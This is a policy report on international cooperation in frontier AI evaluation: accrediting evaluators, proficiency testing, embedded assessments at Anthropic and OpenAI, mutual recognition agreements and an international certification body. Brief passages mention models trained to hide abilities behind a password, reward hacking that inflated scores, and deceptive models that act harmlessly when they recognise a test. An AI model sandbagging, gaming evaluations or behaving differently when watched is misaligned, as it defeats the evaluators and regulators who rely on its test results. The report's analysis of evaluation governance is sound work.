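| Developing evaluations | Design joint tests of released models | Accredit evaluation developers consistently | Share methods and tools | Develop tests that need highly sensitive information or access |
| Conducting evaluations | Run joint tests of released models | Agree on who evaluates which systems | Share tools | Run tests that need sensitive information or access |
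| Interpreting evaluations | Recognise each other's results | Meet regularly to discuss interpretation | Share interpretations | Interpret the same results independently where methods are uncertain |

Thurnherr and colleagues thought coordination would best suit much of this work and suggested starting with a memorandum of understanding. UK AISI could lead on new methods, frontier capabilities and open-source tools, while the AI Office could focus on standardising evaluations, building them into regulation and supporting outside evaluators. They also thought that British work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks could help the AI Office and help developers show that they comply with the AI Act.

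The division made obvious sense in March 2025, when UK AISI had evaluated 16 models and the AI Office none. The gap has since narrowed, and by July 2025 the AI Office was running cyber tests. The EU would save the most by relying on Britain for tests it cannot run itself, but many of those tests need sensitive information, which the brief gives as a reason to work separately. Britain's access to new models is also uncertain, as the White House's September 2026 request to withhold them showed.

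### Keeping the tests current

One objection is that models improve faster than governments negotiate, so an agreed protocol would soon be obsolete. When the institutes used GSM8K in 2024, they already thought it was probably too easy to distinguish between leading models. UK AISI's Zero Energy network separated GPT-5.6 Sol from GPT-6 Astra, but it can't rank models that beat it every time. Public tasks may also end up in training data.

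States can get round much of this by agreeing on a standard procedure for setting budgets, counting attempts, marking answers and handling crashes, and by drawing tasks from a hidden pool that they regularly refresh. Hiding the tasks would also make it harder for developers to train models for the test. NIST launched a programme in 2026 that does not show models its test data in advance, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. So far it covers only image analysis, in quantum science and two other fields, according to Bordoloi's *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment* (2026).

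Renewing the tasks makes scores harder to compare over time. The agent exercise showed how much results depend on the benchmark, so a fall from 60% to 40% might only mean that the new tasks are harder. States would need to run old and new tasks on the same models for a while to learn how the scores relate. They could also use a form of proficiency testing, in which every institute tests the same reference model, to check that all the institutes follow the procedure in the same way.

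The procedure will also become outdated if it contains fixed numbers. A limit of 2.5 million tokens was ample for the agents of 2025, but Seah and colleagues caution that it might be too low for more capable models. States would do better to agree on a rule, such as raising the budget until the score stops improving. The newest models' scores may still be rising when the money runs out, so the protocol would also need a spending cap, and regulators would have to treat the score from any test that reached the cap as a minimum estimate of the model's capability.

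## Accrediting evaluators so that their reports count abroad

A careless evaluator can get a bad result even with a good protocol, so a regulator who receives a foreign report needs some reason to trust the people who ran the test. Vetting every foreign evaluator would take much of the effort that accepting foreign reports saves. Many other industries rely on accreditation, in which an authorised body formally confirms that a laboratory is competent and impartial for a defined kind of test. Several proposals would extend accreditation to AI evaluators.

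### How a laboratory's results cross borders

Suppose a laboratory in Singapore measures lead in toys and wants regulators abroad to trust its reports. It starts by meeting ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories. Among other things, the standard requires competent staff, suitable equipment, methods that the laboratory has shown to work, an estimate of the uncertainty in its results, and safeguards against pressure from clients.

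Assessors from SAC, Singapore's accreditation body, then examine the laboratory and watch its staff at work. If they are satisfied, SAC accredits the laboratory for named tests only. Accreditation to test toys for lead does not show that a laboratory can find bacteria in milk. SAC itself must meet ISO/IEC 17011, the standard for accreditation bodies.

Accreditation bodies also review one another against ISO/IEC 17011. Those that pass join an arrangement under which each treats the others' accreditations as equivalent to its own. The International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) ran the arrangement for laboratories, and the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) ran a similar one for bodies that certify products, management systems and people. According to *The Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated*, by the American accreditation body ANAB, both arrangements dated from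 2000, and the two organisations voted in 2019 to merge.

The new organisation, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated, began full operations on 1 January 2026. Its Multilateral Recognition Arrangement now covers what the ILAC and IAF arrangements covered before (IAF, *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launch Unifies International Accreditation Organizations*, 2026). Accreditations issued under the old arrangements remain valid, and SAC has confirmed this for its own.

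UKAS, the British accreditation body, overstates the legal position when it sums up the principle as "accredited once, accepted everywhere". The members of the arrangement are accreditation bodies, and a foreign regulator can still refuse a report unless its own rules require it to accept one. IAF therefore advises regulators to prepare to refer to the new arrangement in their laws and specifications.

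### Proficiency testing

An assessor can see how a laboratory works without learning whether its results are right, so accredited laboratories also take part in proficiency testing. An organiser sends many laboratories the same sample, such as a powder containing a carefully measured amount of lead, and compares their results with a reference result.

One common score is E_n:

E_n = (laboratory's result − reference result) / √(U_lab² + U_ref²)

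Each U is an expanded uncertainty, a margin around a result, normally set to give about 95% coverage. A laboratory passes if E_n is from −1 to 1.

Suppose the reference result is 55 ± 5 (the numbers here are invented). A laboratory that reports 48 ± 6 is 7 too low. Dividing 7 by √(6² + 5²), or about 7.8, gives an E_n of size 0.90, so the laboratory passes. A laboratory that reports 42 ± 6 is 13 too low, so its E_n has a size of 1.66 and it fails.

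The same laboratory could pass by stating a larger uncertainty. If it reported 42 ± 15, its score would be 0.82. Organisers therefore also need to check that the stated uncertainty is reasonable and small enough for the result to be useful.

This matters for AI evaluators because many of their tests are small. An evaluator that attempts each of the 40 Cybench hacking challenges once could have an uncertainty of up to about 15 points from chance alone. Two such evaluators could differ by 20 points and still agree according to E_n. With ten attempts per challenge, the uncertainty falls to at most 5 points, and the two results could differ by at most about 7 points and still agree.

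In the Network's 2024 pilot, a proficiency test would have flagged Singapore's first maths score of 89.9%. If the American score of 96.4% had been the reference and each result had an uncertainty of 2 points, Singapore's E_n would have had a magnitude of 2.3, which is a clear fail. The corrected score would have passed easily. A laboratory that fails a proficiency test is supposed to look for such errors.

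### What could serve as the reference result

Most of the accreditation system has a plausible counterpart for AI evaluators.

| Step for a laboratory | Counterpart for an AI evaluator | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Meet ISO/IEC 17025 | Document staff skills, methods, uncertainty and conflicts of interest | Nobody has an agreed way to show that elicitation was good enough |
| Gain accreditation for named tests | Gain accreditation for, say, automated hacking challenges | Tests change faster than most laboratory methods |
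| Have the accreditation body pass peer review | Add AI testing to those reviews | Reviewers would need to understand the tests |
| Take proficiency tests | Test the same model as other evaluators | The model's true capability is unknown |

Accreditation bodies already accredit laboratories that test cryptographic products, so testing software is not itself an obstacle. The lack of a known correct result against which to check an evaluator's measurements is a more serious problem. A chemist can prepare a sample containing a known amount of lead to check a laboratory's results, but nobody can prepare a model with a known level of hacking ability.

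Organisers could use the average score of experienced evaluators as the reference. But if all of them missed the best way to prompt the model, the reference would be too low, and an evaluator who found that way would be penalised. With a reference of 55 ± 5, an evaluator who got 70 ± 6 would score 1.92 and fail, even if the logs showed that the model had solved the extra tasks. For dangerous capabilities, it would be better to use the highest score that any evaluator could support with logs, and to fail only evaluators who fell well below it. The reference would then be a minimum estimate of the model's ability, which organisers could raise whenever someone did better.

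An organiser could also test evaluators on a model with a known hidden ability. Researchers have trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. The organiser could send evaluators such a model without the password and see how much of the ability they recovered. The model's performance with the password would serve as the reference result. But a deliberately hidden ability may be easier or harder to bring out than one that a model acquired in ordinary training.

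Organisers could also test only how evaluators mark results. They would send every evaluator the same logs, some containing crashes, partial successes or reward hacking, and compare the marks with those of an expert panel. Reward hacking roughly doubled METR's first estimate for GPT-5.4, so skill in marking can matter a great deal. This is probably the easiest proficiency test to start with, because it needs no access to the model and the logs don't change.

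Where evaluators do test a model, they all need to receive the same one. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* points out that a system that passed last month may behave differently today. With a downloadable model, the organiser can give every evaluator the same fixed copy, but skill in testing it may not carry over to the newest closed models. Hazardous material is another obstacle, because institutes that withhold their biological test sets from one another are unlikely to send them to every applicant.

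A reference result is even harder to find for tests of how a model tends to behave. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a deceptive model that recognises a test could appear harmless during it but act differently in real use. Every evaluator in a proficiency test might then pass by reporting the same reassuring answer.

### Proposals for accrediting AI evaluators

AEF-1, from the AI Evaluator Forum, is the closest thing to an existing standard for third-party AI evaluators. According to Christoph, it sets minimum operating conditions on independence, depth of access and transparency. These are mostly conditions for a fair evaluation, and an evaluator could meet them and still be bad at eliciting a model's capabilities. AEF-1 would therefore complement a competence standard like ISO/IEC 17025 but could not replace it.

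Some of those conditions also depend on the developer. An evaluator might get enough access at one company and too little at another, so a single certificate for the organisation would not show whether a particular report met the standard. Regulators would need a statement of the evaluator's working conditions with each report. Transluce, a nonprofit evaluator, plans to use AEF-1 to provide such a statement for its work at OpenAI.

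Christoph wanted the European Commission to endorse minimum conditions based on AEF-1 and to start designing a simple form of accreditation, which newcomers could obtain in six months. If the process took longer, the models on which an applicant had shown its skill could be out of date before it was accredited. Christoph does not say what an applicant would have to do in those six months. That would probably be enough time to check an evaluator's conflicts of interest and security and to run one or two proficiency tests, but it is a short time in which to judge whether the evaluator can handle unfamiliar models.

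The UK government has planned to start with people rather than firms. Its September 2025 roadmap for third-party AI assurance, which covers all AI, not just frontier models, proposed a consortium to write a voluntary code of ethics and develop a skills framework. These could lead to professional certification or registration. The roadmap left the accreditation of assurance firms for later because the standards for it were still immature. A register of qualified people would help a foreign regulator somewhat, but good evaluators can still work for an organisation that has a conflict of interest or poor access to the models it tests.

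Article 39 of the EU's AI Act already lets a conformity assessment body established in a non-EU country do the work of a notified body, which is an organisation that EU states authorise to assess products. The EU must first have an agreement with that country, and the foreign body must meet the requirements for notified bodies or ensure an equivalent level of compliance.

Article 39 of the EU AI Act provides a route for foreign evaluators to act as notified bodies, which assess high-risk AI systems such as some biometric systems and AI in products like medical devices. The Act's duties for general-purpose models are in a separate chapter that gives notified bodies no role, so Article 39 would not let a British or American evaluator approve a frontier model for the EU market.

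Foreign evaluators can contribute in less formal ways. The Commission may appoint independent experts to evaluate a general-purpose model on its behalf. The Code of Practice also asks developers to use qualified outside evaluators to assess systemic risks, with some exceptions, such as when a developer has searched and found none. A list of accredited evaluators could make that exception harder to use, because the AI Office could see which evaluators were available.

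### Independence inside Anthropic and OpenAI

A laboratory can buy a toy in a shop to test it, but an evaluator that wants to test an unreleased model or read a developer's internal records needs the developer's permission, and the developer can attach conditions. ISO/IEC 17025 allows laboratories to take money from clients, as most do, but requires them to identify threats to their impartiality and deal with them.

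In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI each promised to give outside evaluators access like that of employees. On 18 September the AI Evaluator Forum responded with an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which more than 100 people have signed. The letter asks companies to use several independent organisations, give them the access of highly privileged employees, let them publish their findings and protect them from retaliation. The terms that followed meet these conditions to very different degrees.

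| Condition in the Forum's letter | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access like that of highly privileged employees | Tools and workspace roughly like those of Anthropic's own risk teams | A handful of models and selected evaluations, with OpenAI deciding on requests for more |
| Redaction only to protect a few listed interests | Narrow categories in the October terms, but any non-public information in the November assessment | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
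| A time limit on the redaction process | Anthropic cannot veto publication | OpenAI receives the report before release; Transluce's announcement mentions no time limit |
| No payment that depends on the findings | No payment, but free use of models | No payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs |

METR has the better terms. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun work with employee-like access. The team has six members. Anthropic can require redactions in categories such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture, according to Dmytro Syzov (2026), writing in Ukrainian for InternetUA. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

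METR's first big report from inside the company, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), was less open than those terms suggest. The evaluators stated their main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. Anthropic could redact anything non-public from this assessment. The work had begun in August, so an earlier agreement may explain why the terms were different.

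Evaluators can have access to companies' secrets and still publish reports without heavy redaction. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where noted.

OpenAI's terms are stricter. On 16 November, its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced four assessors: METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project and states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff involved. Transluce will be able to examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish results about such models.

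Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it may report that OpenAI declined to attest, according to terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot but argues that it falls short of the chief executive's promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the pilot much more restrictive than that promise.

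The terms are still better than OpenAI's earlier ones. The contracts excerpted in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) required assessors to get written approval before publishing anything and to treat the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. Transluce now has editorial control, apart from the two restrictions on redaction and internal models, and can say publicly if OpenAI's redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

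That last right is useful to a foreign regulator but not enough. A regulator that learns important evidence is missing knows to be careful, but still cannot check the conclusion. Ordinary laboratories also keep clients' secrets, but a regulator can usually demand the full report from the manufacturer. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. An accreditation scheme could require that evaluators also be allowed to give their unredacted findings, in confidence, to any regulator asked to rely on their report.

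Such a requirement would also help evaluators negotiate with developers. At present, an evaluator that turns down poor terms may lose access. If regulators counted only reports that met the accreditation conditions, developers would have a reason to offer better terms.

Money and personal ties are harder to regulate. Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it, though it concedes that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). The Forum's letter allows payment that doesn't depend on the findings, but it excludes evaluators that have other significant business with the developer. Accenture would probably fail that condition because it has had a commercial partnership with Anthropic since December 2025.

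METR took no payment from Anthropic for its assessment, but Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it lacks the independence of a financial auditor and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them.

METR has nonetheless disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This is some evidence of independent judgement, but it does not resolve the concern about access. An accreditation body could address that concern only if losing METR's approval had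 consequences for Anthropic.

### Too few evaluators

Christoph concedes that there are few qualified evaluators. METR's assessment of Anthropic used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR is also one of OpenAI's four assessors, so if it lost its accreditation, both companies would have to replace it.

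The shortage is also international. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, reviewed 24 countries and found that most had relatively well-prepared institutions but were weaker in technical evaluation and verification. Accreditation would initially worsen the shortage, because accreditation bodies would need assessors who understand elicitation, and many of these people already work for evaluators or developers.

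Equipment is also scarce. OpenAI ran its own experiments to test how dangerous its open gpt-oss models could become after hostile fine-tuning, and asked outsiders to review the method. It said that few organisations outside the major developers had the necessary infrastructure and expertise. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that philanthropic funding for evaluators is unpredictable and insufficient, and proposes that developers pay into a common fund. Evaluators' income would then depend less on any one developer's goodwill, though it would still come from the industry.

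Supporters of accreditation can reply that laboratories are accredited for named tests, so an AI evaluator could start with narrow, mature ones. Automated hacking challenges are a good candidate because software can check whether the model found the hidden answer, and the Network has already published advice on running such tests. Accreditation bodies can also grant a flexible scope, which lets a laboratory update its methods within agreed limits without a new assessment each time. An evaluator could then replace old challenges with harder ones and keep its accreditation.

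The tests that are easiest to accredit may miss some of the worst risks. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught recent incidents that arose much earlier in development. It also points out that many risks depend on a company's procedures and monitoring as much as on the model. A regulator might therefore receive a sound, accredited report on hacking challenges and still not learn whether the developer can control its own agents.

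Embedded assessments address those risks, but they resemble inspections more than laboratory tests. METR based its estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before on interviews, internal data and considerable judgement. Different ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times. There is no sample to send to a second laboratory and no reference result for calculating E_n. ISO/IEC 17020, the standard for inspection bodies, allows for professional judgement, so it may suit this work better than ISO/IEC 17025. An accreditation body could use it to check the inspectors' qualifications and conflicts of interest, but a foreign regulator would still have to trust the inspectors' reading of evidence that the regulator may not be allowed to see.

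## Agreements that oblige regulators to accept foreign tests

Accreditation gives a regulator a reason to trust a foreign evaluator, but the regulator can still ignore the evaluator's report. An acceptance agreement would limit that freedom. States have made such agreements, with mixed results, for chemicals, medicines, telecoms equipment, aircraft and, under the Common Criteria, secure computer products.

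### The weak duty in WTO law

Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) already have a weak duty of this kind. Article 6.1 of the WTO's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* requires them to accept the results of each other's conformity assessments "whenever possible", even when the foreign procedure differs from their own. But the importing state must first be satisfied that the foreign procedure gives equivalent assurance that a product meets the rules.

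The importing state may want to consult the exporting state about whether its testing bodies are competent and will stay competent. It may also limit acceptance to bodies that the exporting government has designated. If accreditation shows that a testing body follows international guides, the importing state has to count that in the body's favour. Article 6.3 encourages but does not require members to be willing to negotiate recognition agreements when another member asks.

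Suppose Japan required a cyber evaluation of every frontier model, and an American agency had already tested one of them with classified benchmarks. Japan could probably refuse the American result without breaking Article 6, because it could not judge whether a test it had never seen was equivalent to its own.

Article 6 may not apply to most frontier models, because the agreement covers products and developers mostly sell access to their models over the internet, which looks more like a service. A downloadable model might be easier to class as a product. Article 6 also has little effect where testing is voluntary.

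### The clauses of a stronger agreement

The US and the European Community (now the EU) took on firmer duties in their 1998 *Agreement on Mutual Recognition*. It has general terms and six annexes, each covering a different sector. A frontier AI agreement could use the same structure, with separate annexes for cyber tests, biological tests and so on.

An American laboratory tests a product against European requirements, and European authorities accept its finding, but neither side agreed to accept the other's standards. Under a similar agreement for AI, UK AISI would test a model against the EU's AI Act, not against British views of acceptable risk. The scope clause would have to state which legal duties a foreign evaluation can satisfy, which hazards the agreement covers, and whether it applies to models alone or also to the systems built on them.

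Under the general terms, each government proposes testing bodies on its own territory, and the other has 60 days to confirm or oppose them. A government normally needs documented evidence against a body's competence or compliance to keep it off the list. The government that proposed a body must also keep auditing it. A frontier AI list would have to state, as accreditation does, which tests each evaluator may run. Government institutes are a harder case, because a state that proposed its own institute would be vouching for itself. The annex on medicines deals with this by having each side assess the other's government inspectorates directly.

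The annexes differ on what an authority must do with a foreign result. For telecoms equipment, it must recognise the result without further assessment. Under the 1998 annex for medicines, authorities were only expected to "normally" endorse foreign inspection reports. In its 2017 replacement, the *United States–European Union Amended Sectoral Annex for Pharmaceutical Good Manufacturing Practices*, to accept a document means "to rely on the factual findings" in it.

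The 2017 wording would suit frontier AI best. A regulator would have to accept that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into UK AISI's test network in all 12 runs under the stated conditions, but could still decide for itself whether to allow the model. Reports that a model failed would need an extra condition for acceptance, perhaps that the evaluator had spent a minimum budget and the score had stopped improving.

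Before the duties began, the two sides had a trial period to build confidence in each other's testers. It lasted 18 months for recreational boats, two years for telecoms equipment and three years for medicines and medical devices. Officials were to exchange reports, train together and observe inspections. AI institutes have begun this work through joint exercises, but an agreement would need to set a standard for passing the trial. For example, two institutes might have to test the same five models separately and get scores within an agreed margin. It would make sense to set the trial's length by number of evaluations instead of years, because testing methods could become obsolete during a three-year trial.

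Each side must normally give the other 60 days' notice of rule changes and must protect trade secrets. Under the 2017 annex, an authority must provide a requested inspection document within 30 days, and both sides run alert systems for problems such as recalls. Thirty days is too long if someone finds a way around the safeguards of a model already in use, so a frontier AI agreement would need a much faster alert. The agreement would also have to settle who may see full reports, logs and hazardous test questions, and whether the developer can object. Otherwise regulators might have to accept conclusions drawn from evidence as heavily redacted as that in METR's assessment of Anthropic.

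Regulators may still act against a dangerous product, for instance by banning or recalling it, as long as they tell the other side why within 15 days. Under the 2017 annex, they may also inspect a medicines factory in the other's territory, though this should be exceptional and the local authority may join them. In a frontier AI agreement, a right to retest would be useful only if the agreement, or national laws behind it, gave the second state the same access to models as the first. An institute can't retest an unreleased model, or one with its safeguards removed, unless the developer supplies it.

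If the governments' committees cannot settle a complaint about a testing body within about three weeks, the side that complained can insist that the body be suspended. The body's earlier results still count unless a regulator decides otherwise, for example on safety grounds. For frontier AI, the opposite default might be safer in some cases. If a body were suspended because test questions had leaked into training data, regulators would have reason to doubt its earlier results too.

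Finally, either side can leave the whole agreement or a single annex with six months' notice. When the agreement between the EU and Switzerland stopped applying to medical devices on 26 May 2021, Swiss manufacturers had to meet the same obligations as those from other non-EU countries, according to Chambers' *Mutual recognition of medical devices between the EU and Switzerland* (2026). A package that the EU moved to sign in February 2026 may restore recognition for these devices.

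A frontier AI agreement would need a rule on whether evaluations already under way still count when a state leaves. It should also cover interference by states that remain in the agreement, such as a request like the one the White House made in September 2026 to withhold models from British testers.

### When the model changes after the test

If a manufacturer modified equipment after approval, the 1998 telecoms annex allowed authorities during the trial period to carry out only the checks they needed to establish that the equipment still conformed. Article 5.2.7 of the *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* contains much the same rule for products in general.

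This is harder to apply to an AI model. A developer can retrain it, change its safeguards or connect it to new tools, sometimes without changing its name. An agreement would have to say which changes require which new tests, perhaps along these lines:

| Change | Possible rule |
|---|---|
| New layout or wording in the app | Keep all results |
| Changed safeguards | Repeat the safeguard tests but keep the results on capabilities |
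| New tools or a larger computing budget | Repeat any test that the change could affect |
| Further training | Repeat the full evaluation, unless a shorter check justifies keeping some results |

Under these rules, UK AISI's hacking test of GPT-6.2 Astra would still count after OpenAI tightened the safeguards for release, because the institute ran it with the model's cyber safeguards off.

A shorter check may miss a real change. Suppose a model solved 42% of 200 hacking tasks, and after an update the evaluator repeats 50 of them. If the true success rate is still about 42%, the 95% margin on the new score is

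1.96 × √(0.42 × 0.58 / 50) ≈ 0.14

or 14 percentage points either way. The check could therefore easily miss a ten-point rise. Comparing the results task by task would help somewhat, but an agreement would still need to fix both the size of the check and the rise that triggers a full evaluation.

Developers would have to record exactly which version the evaluators tested and report every later change that might matter. Results would also need an expiry date, because people may find better ways to use a model even if it hasn't changed.

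### Medicines and medical devices under the 1998 agreement

Dickinson (1997) reported in *FDA Confronts Mutual Recognition Reality* that officials from the EU and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not reconciled their differences over the agreement by the planned signing date in May 1997.

The medicines annex covered inspections of drug factories and never required either side to approve a drug because the other had. The 1998 version gave the two sides three years to decide whether their inspection systems were equivalent, and they had to agree on a list of equivalent authorities. That version was "never fully implemented", according to the European Medicines Agency's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2026).

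The 2017 version was easier to start. Each side now decides which of the other's authorities to recognise, and recognition can begin with some EU countries before others are ready. The main duties were due to begin in November 2017, or later if the FDA had not yet assessed at least eight national authorities. The FDA still needed years to prepare. *Measuring the Impact of the Pharmaceutical Annex* (Abdoo, 2019) describes how, from 2014, the FDA sent experts to watch EU officials audit all 28 national inspectorates. It recognised the last of them for human medicines in July 2019, 21 years after the original signing.

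The agreement did then save work. By December 2019 the FDA had deferred 157 inspections in the EU after reviewing information from European inspectors. The EU had also carried out 29 inspections at the FDA's request, and the FDA had carried out 14 at the EU's. Importers, however, had to keep repeating certain batch checks on American medicines until the FDA had recognised every EU authority.

The FDA finished recognising the EU's veterinary authorities in May 2026, but the scheme still excludes human vaccines. Abdoo, an FDA official, reports that a National Academies committee found surprisingly little data on the successes and problems of such agreements worldwide. The 157 deferred inspections are therefore better evidence that the scheme saves effort than that it makes medicines safer.

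The medical-device annex went less well. It would have let European bodies inspect manufacturers of any device against US requirements, but they could assess the devices themselves only when the risk was low or medium, as with hearing aids and wheelchairs. When the three-year trial ended in December 2001, neither side was ready to list any testing bodies, according to *The US/EU Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2002), a joint progress report by the FDA and other American and European officials. The two sides extended the trial by two years. In the following year, the FDA confirmed that two European bodies met its criteria and carried out six joint audits with European auditors.

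Recognition has worked better for telecoms equipment, and NIST still supports it for telecoms and for electromagnetic compatibility (whether devices interfere with one another). Foreign laboratories are probably easier to trust in those sectors because instruments can measure most of what matters. Inspecting a factory takes more judgement, as does deciding whether an evaluator tried hard enough to make a model succeed. Frontier models tested for dangerous abilities are also the kind of high-risk product that the device annex left out.

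### The OECD's system for chemicals

The strongest precedent is the OECD's Mutual Acceptance of Data system. In 1981 the OECD's governing council decided that safety data from tests in one member country "shall be accepted" in the others if the laboratories had followed the OECD's Test Guidelines and its Principles of Good Laboratory Practice (quoted in a presentation published by the oil industry body Concawe). All 38 OECD members and seven other countries now take part, according to the OECD's *Chemical safety and biosafety*.

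Suppose a company wants to sell a new pesticide in France and Japan, and a German laboratory tests whether it harms fish. The relevant guideline sets out details such as suitable species, exposure time and what to measure. Good laboratory practice covers how the laboratory plans, records and stores the study, so that others can reconstruct it later. German government inspectors check the laboratory and audit some of its finished studies, and experts from other countries periodically evaluate the German inspection programme. The Japanese regulator must then accept the fish data. It may still interpret them differently from the French regulator and ban the pesticide. If it doubts the study, it can ask the German authorities for an audit.

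Companies have a lot to gain from these agreements. Testing one new active ingredient for health and environmental effects costs a pesticide company about €21.5 million, according to the OECD. The latest estimate of total net savings, in the OECD's *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management* (2019), is about €309 million a year. The previous estimate, from 2006–08 data, was around €177 million, according to the OECD. APEC's *OECD Mutual Acceptance of Data for Chemicals* shows that the latest figure is €317.87 million in savings minus €8.835 million in costs. It also reports that laboratories need 32,702 fewer animals a year to test new industrial chemicals.

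The €309 million covers a broader chemicals programme, although the OECD's topic page attributes all of it to the data system. The total includes savings from common report formats and from computer methods that predict a chemical's properties without a new test. The estimate also relies on surveys of governments and of the companies that benefit. The Concawe presentation cites an older OECD estimate that avoiding duplicate tests alone saved at least €150 million a year.

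### Scale AI's arrangement and OpenAI's proposal

The closest attempt for AI came in February 2025, when Scale AI, which supplies training data and evaluations, announced an arrangement with the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor. The two would develop tests together and Scale would run them. Developers could then test a model once and share the results with institutes in other countries "if desired". The tests would probably cover maths, reasoning and coding, which are not the abilities that worry regulators most.

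Under this arrangement, the developer decided whether to take the tests and who would see the results, so it could share only good scores. No foreign institute promised anything in return, and one that received a report from Scale could still run its own test.

Scale promised more details within weeks and hoped to set up similar programmes with other members of the Network. There is no public sign that any government has since counted a Scale test towards a legal requirement. In June 2025 Meta, which develops its own frontier models, took a 49% stake in Scale. An acceptance agreement would have needed a rule on whether an evaluator partly owned by a developer could stay on the list of accepted evaluators.

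OpenAI has called on national institutes to "recognize trusted evidence", but each institute would still decide what to trust. The company also wants governments to have trusted channels for sharing findings about risks. Those channels could supply the information-sharing part of an acceptance agreement, but by themselves they would not oblige a regulator to accept the findings it receives.

### What frontier AI lacks

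Frontier AI has nothing as detailed as the OECD's Test Guidelines. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) said that standards for measuring and testing frontier AI needed more work, and that the main international standards bodies typically revise their standards every five years. The Network has moved faster than that, but evaluators could follow its July 2026 advice and still choose different tasks and budgets. Test methods for chemicals also stay useful for longer than those for AI models, partly because models can learn to recognise a test.

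No government inspectorate checks AI evaluators the way German inspectors check a chemical laboratory. The proposals for accreditation could fill part of this gap, and institutes could review one another's work. Giving foreign reviewers access to classified tests or a developer's secrets would still be difficult.

Chemicals also change less than AI models. A pesticide's active ingredient is the same substance in Japan and Canada, and a regulator can obtain a sample. An AI developer can alter a model after the test or offer different versions in the two countries, and it controls access to the version without safeguards.

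The other large gap is the lack of legal testing requirements in some countries. Chemicals regulators in many countries require safety data before they allow a product, so a duty to accept foreign data saves companies from repeating compulsory tests. The EU AI Office is backed by such a requirement, but UK AISI and CAISI are not. Institutes could write common guidelines and start inspecting evaluators, but only legislatures can create the legal requirements that a foreign test would satisfy.

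## Certifying a country's regulation instead of each model

Under an acceptance agreement, regulators still have to read a foreign report on every model. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes checking each country's regulation instead. An International AI Organization (IAIO) would set minimum standards for how states regulate frontier AI and certify the states that meet them. Each state would still regulate its own developers, and certified states would restrict trade in AI with uncertified ones. The proposal excludes AI that governments build for military or intelligence use. No state has yet set up such an organisation.

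### From minimum standards to trade bans

The IAIO would start by writing standards with national regulators, developers and outside experts. These would form a common floor, a minimum that every participating state applies and may exceed. Trager and colleagues thought states could agree most easily on threats to public safety. They would leave matters such as privacy, on which the EU, the US and China differ, to national law. Their sketch of the floor has three licences:

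- Models: a developer that plans to train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold, would first tell its regulator about the data, hardware and training method. The developer or a third party would evaluate the model's risks, and the regulator would control access to it after release.
- Developers: a company that trains large models would have to show that its systems are secure and that it has followed the rules in the past.
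- Data centres: an operator with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would have to account for them, turn away unlicensed developers and report customers who train frontier models.

The IAIO would then audit each state to check whether it had put the standards into law and whether its regulator could reliably enforce them. A state that passed would get a certificate. If a state lacked the staff to monitor its developers, it could ask the IAIO to do so, but it would still have to impose any penalties itself.

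Certified states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states. The ban could cover a car designed with a model from an uncertified state, as well as the model itself. Certified states could also refuse to export chips, models and other inputs to uncertified states.

In a stronger version, a state would have to write these bans into its own law to be eligible for a certificate. Governments often hesitate to punish a state that breaks an agreement, because each would rather another government bore the burden. If the bans were already law, governments would have to act together to avoid enforcing them. Trager and colleagues concede that this version would be harder to launch. If a few large markets left, it might shrink to the weaker version or collapse.

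The proposal gives the least detail on how a state would lose its certificate. A state must stay in full compliance to keep it, but the proposal sets no interval between audits and describes no warning stage or appeal.

### Aviation, shipping and financial crime

Trager and colleagues modelled the IAIO on two UN agencies, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the International Maritime Organization (IMO), and on the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing.

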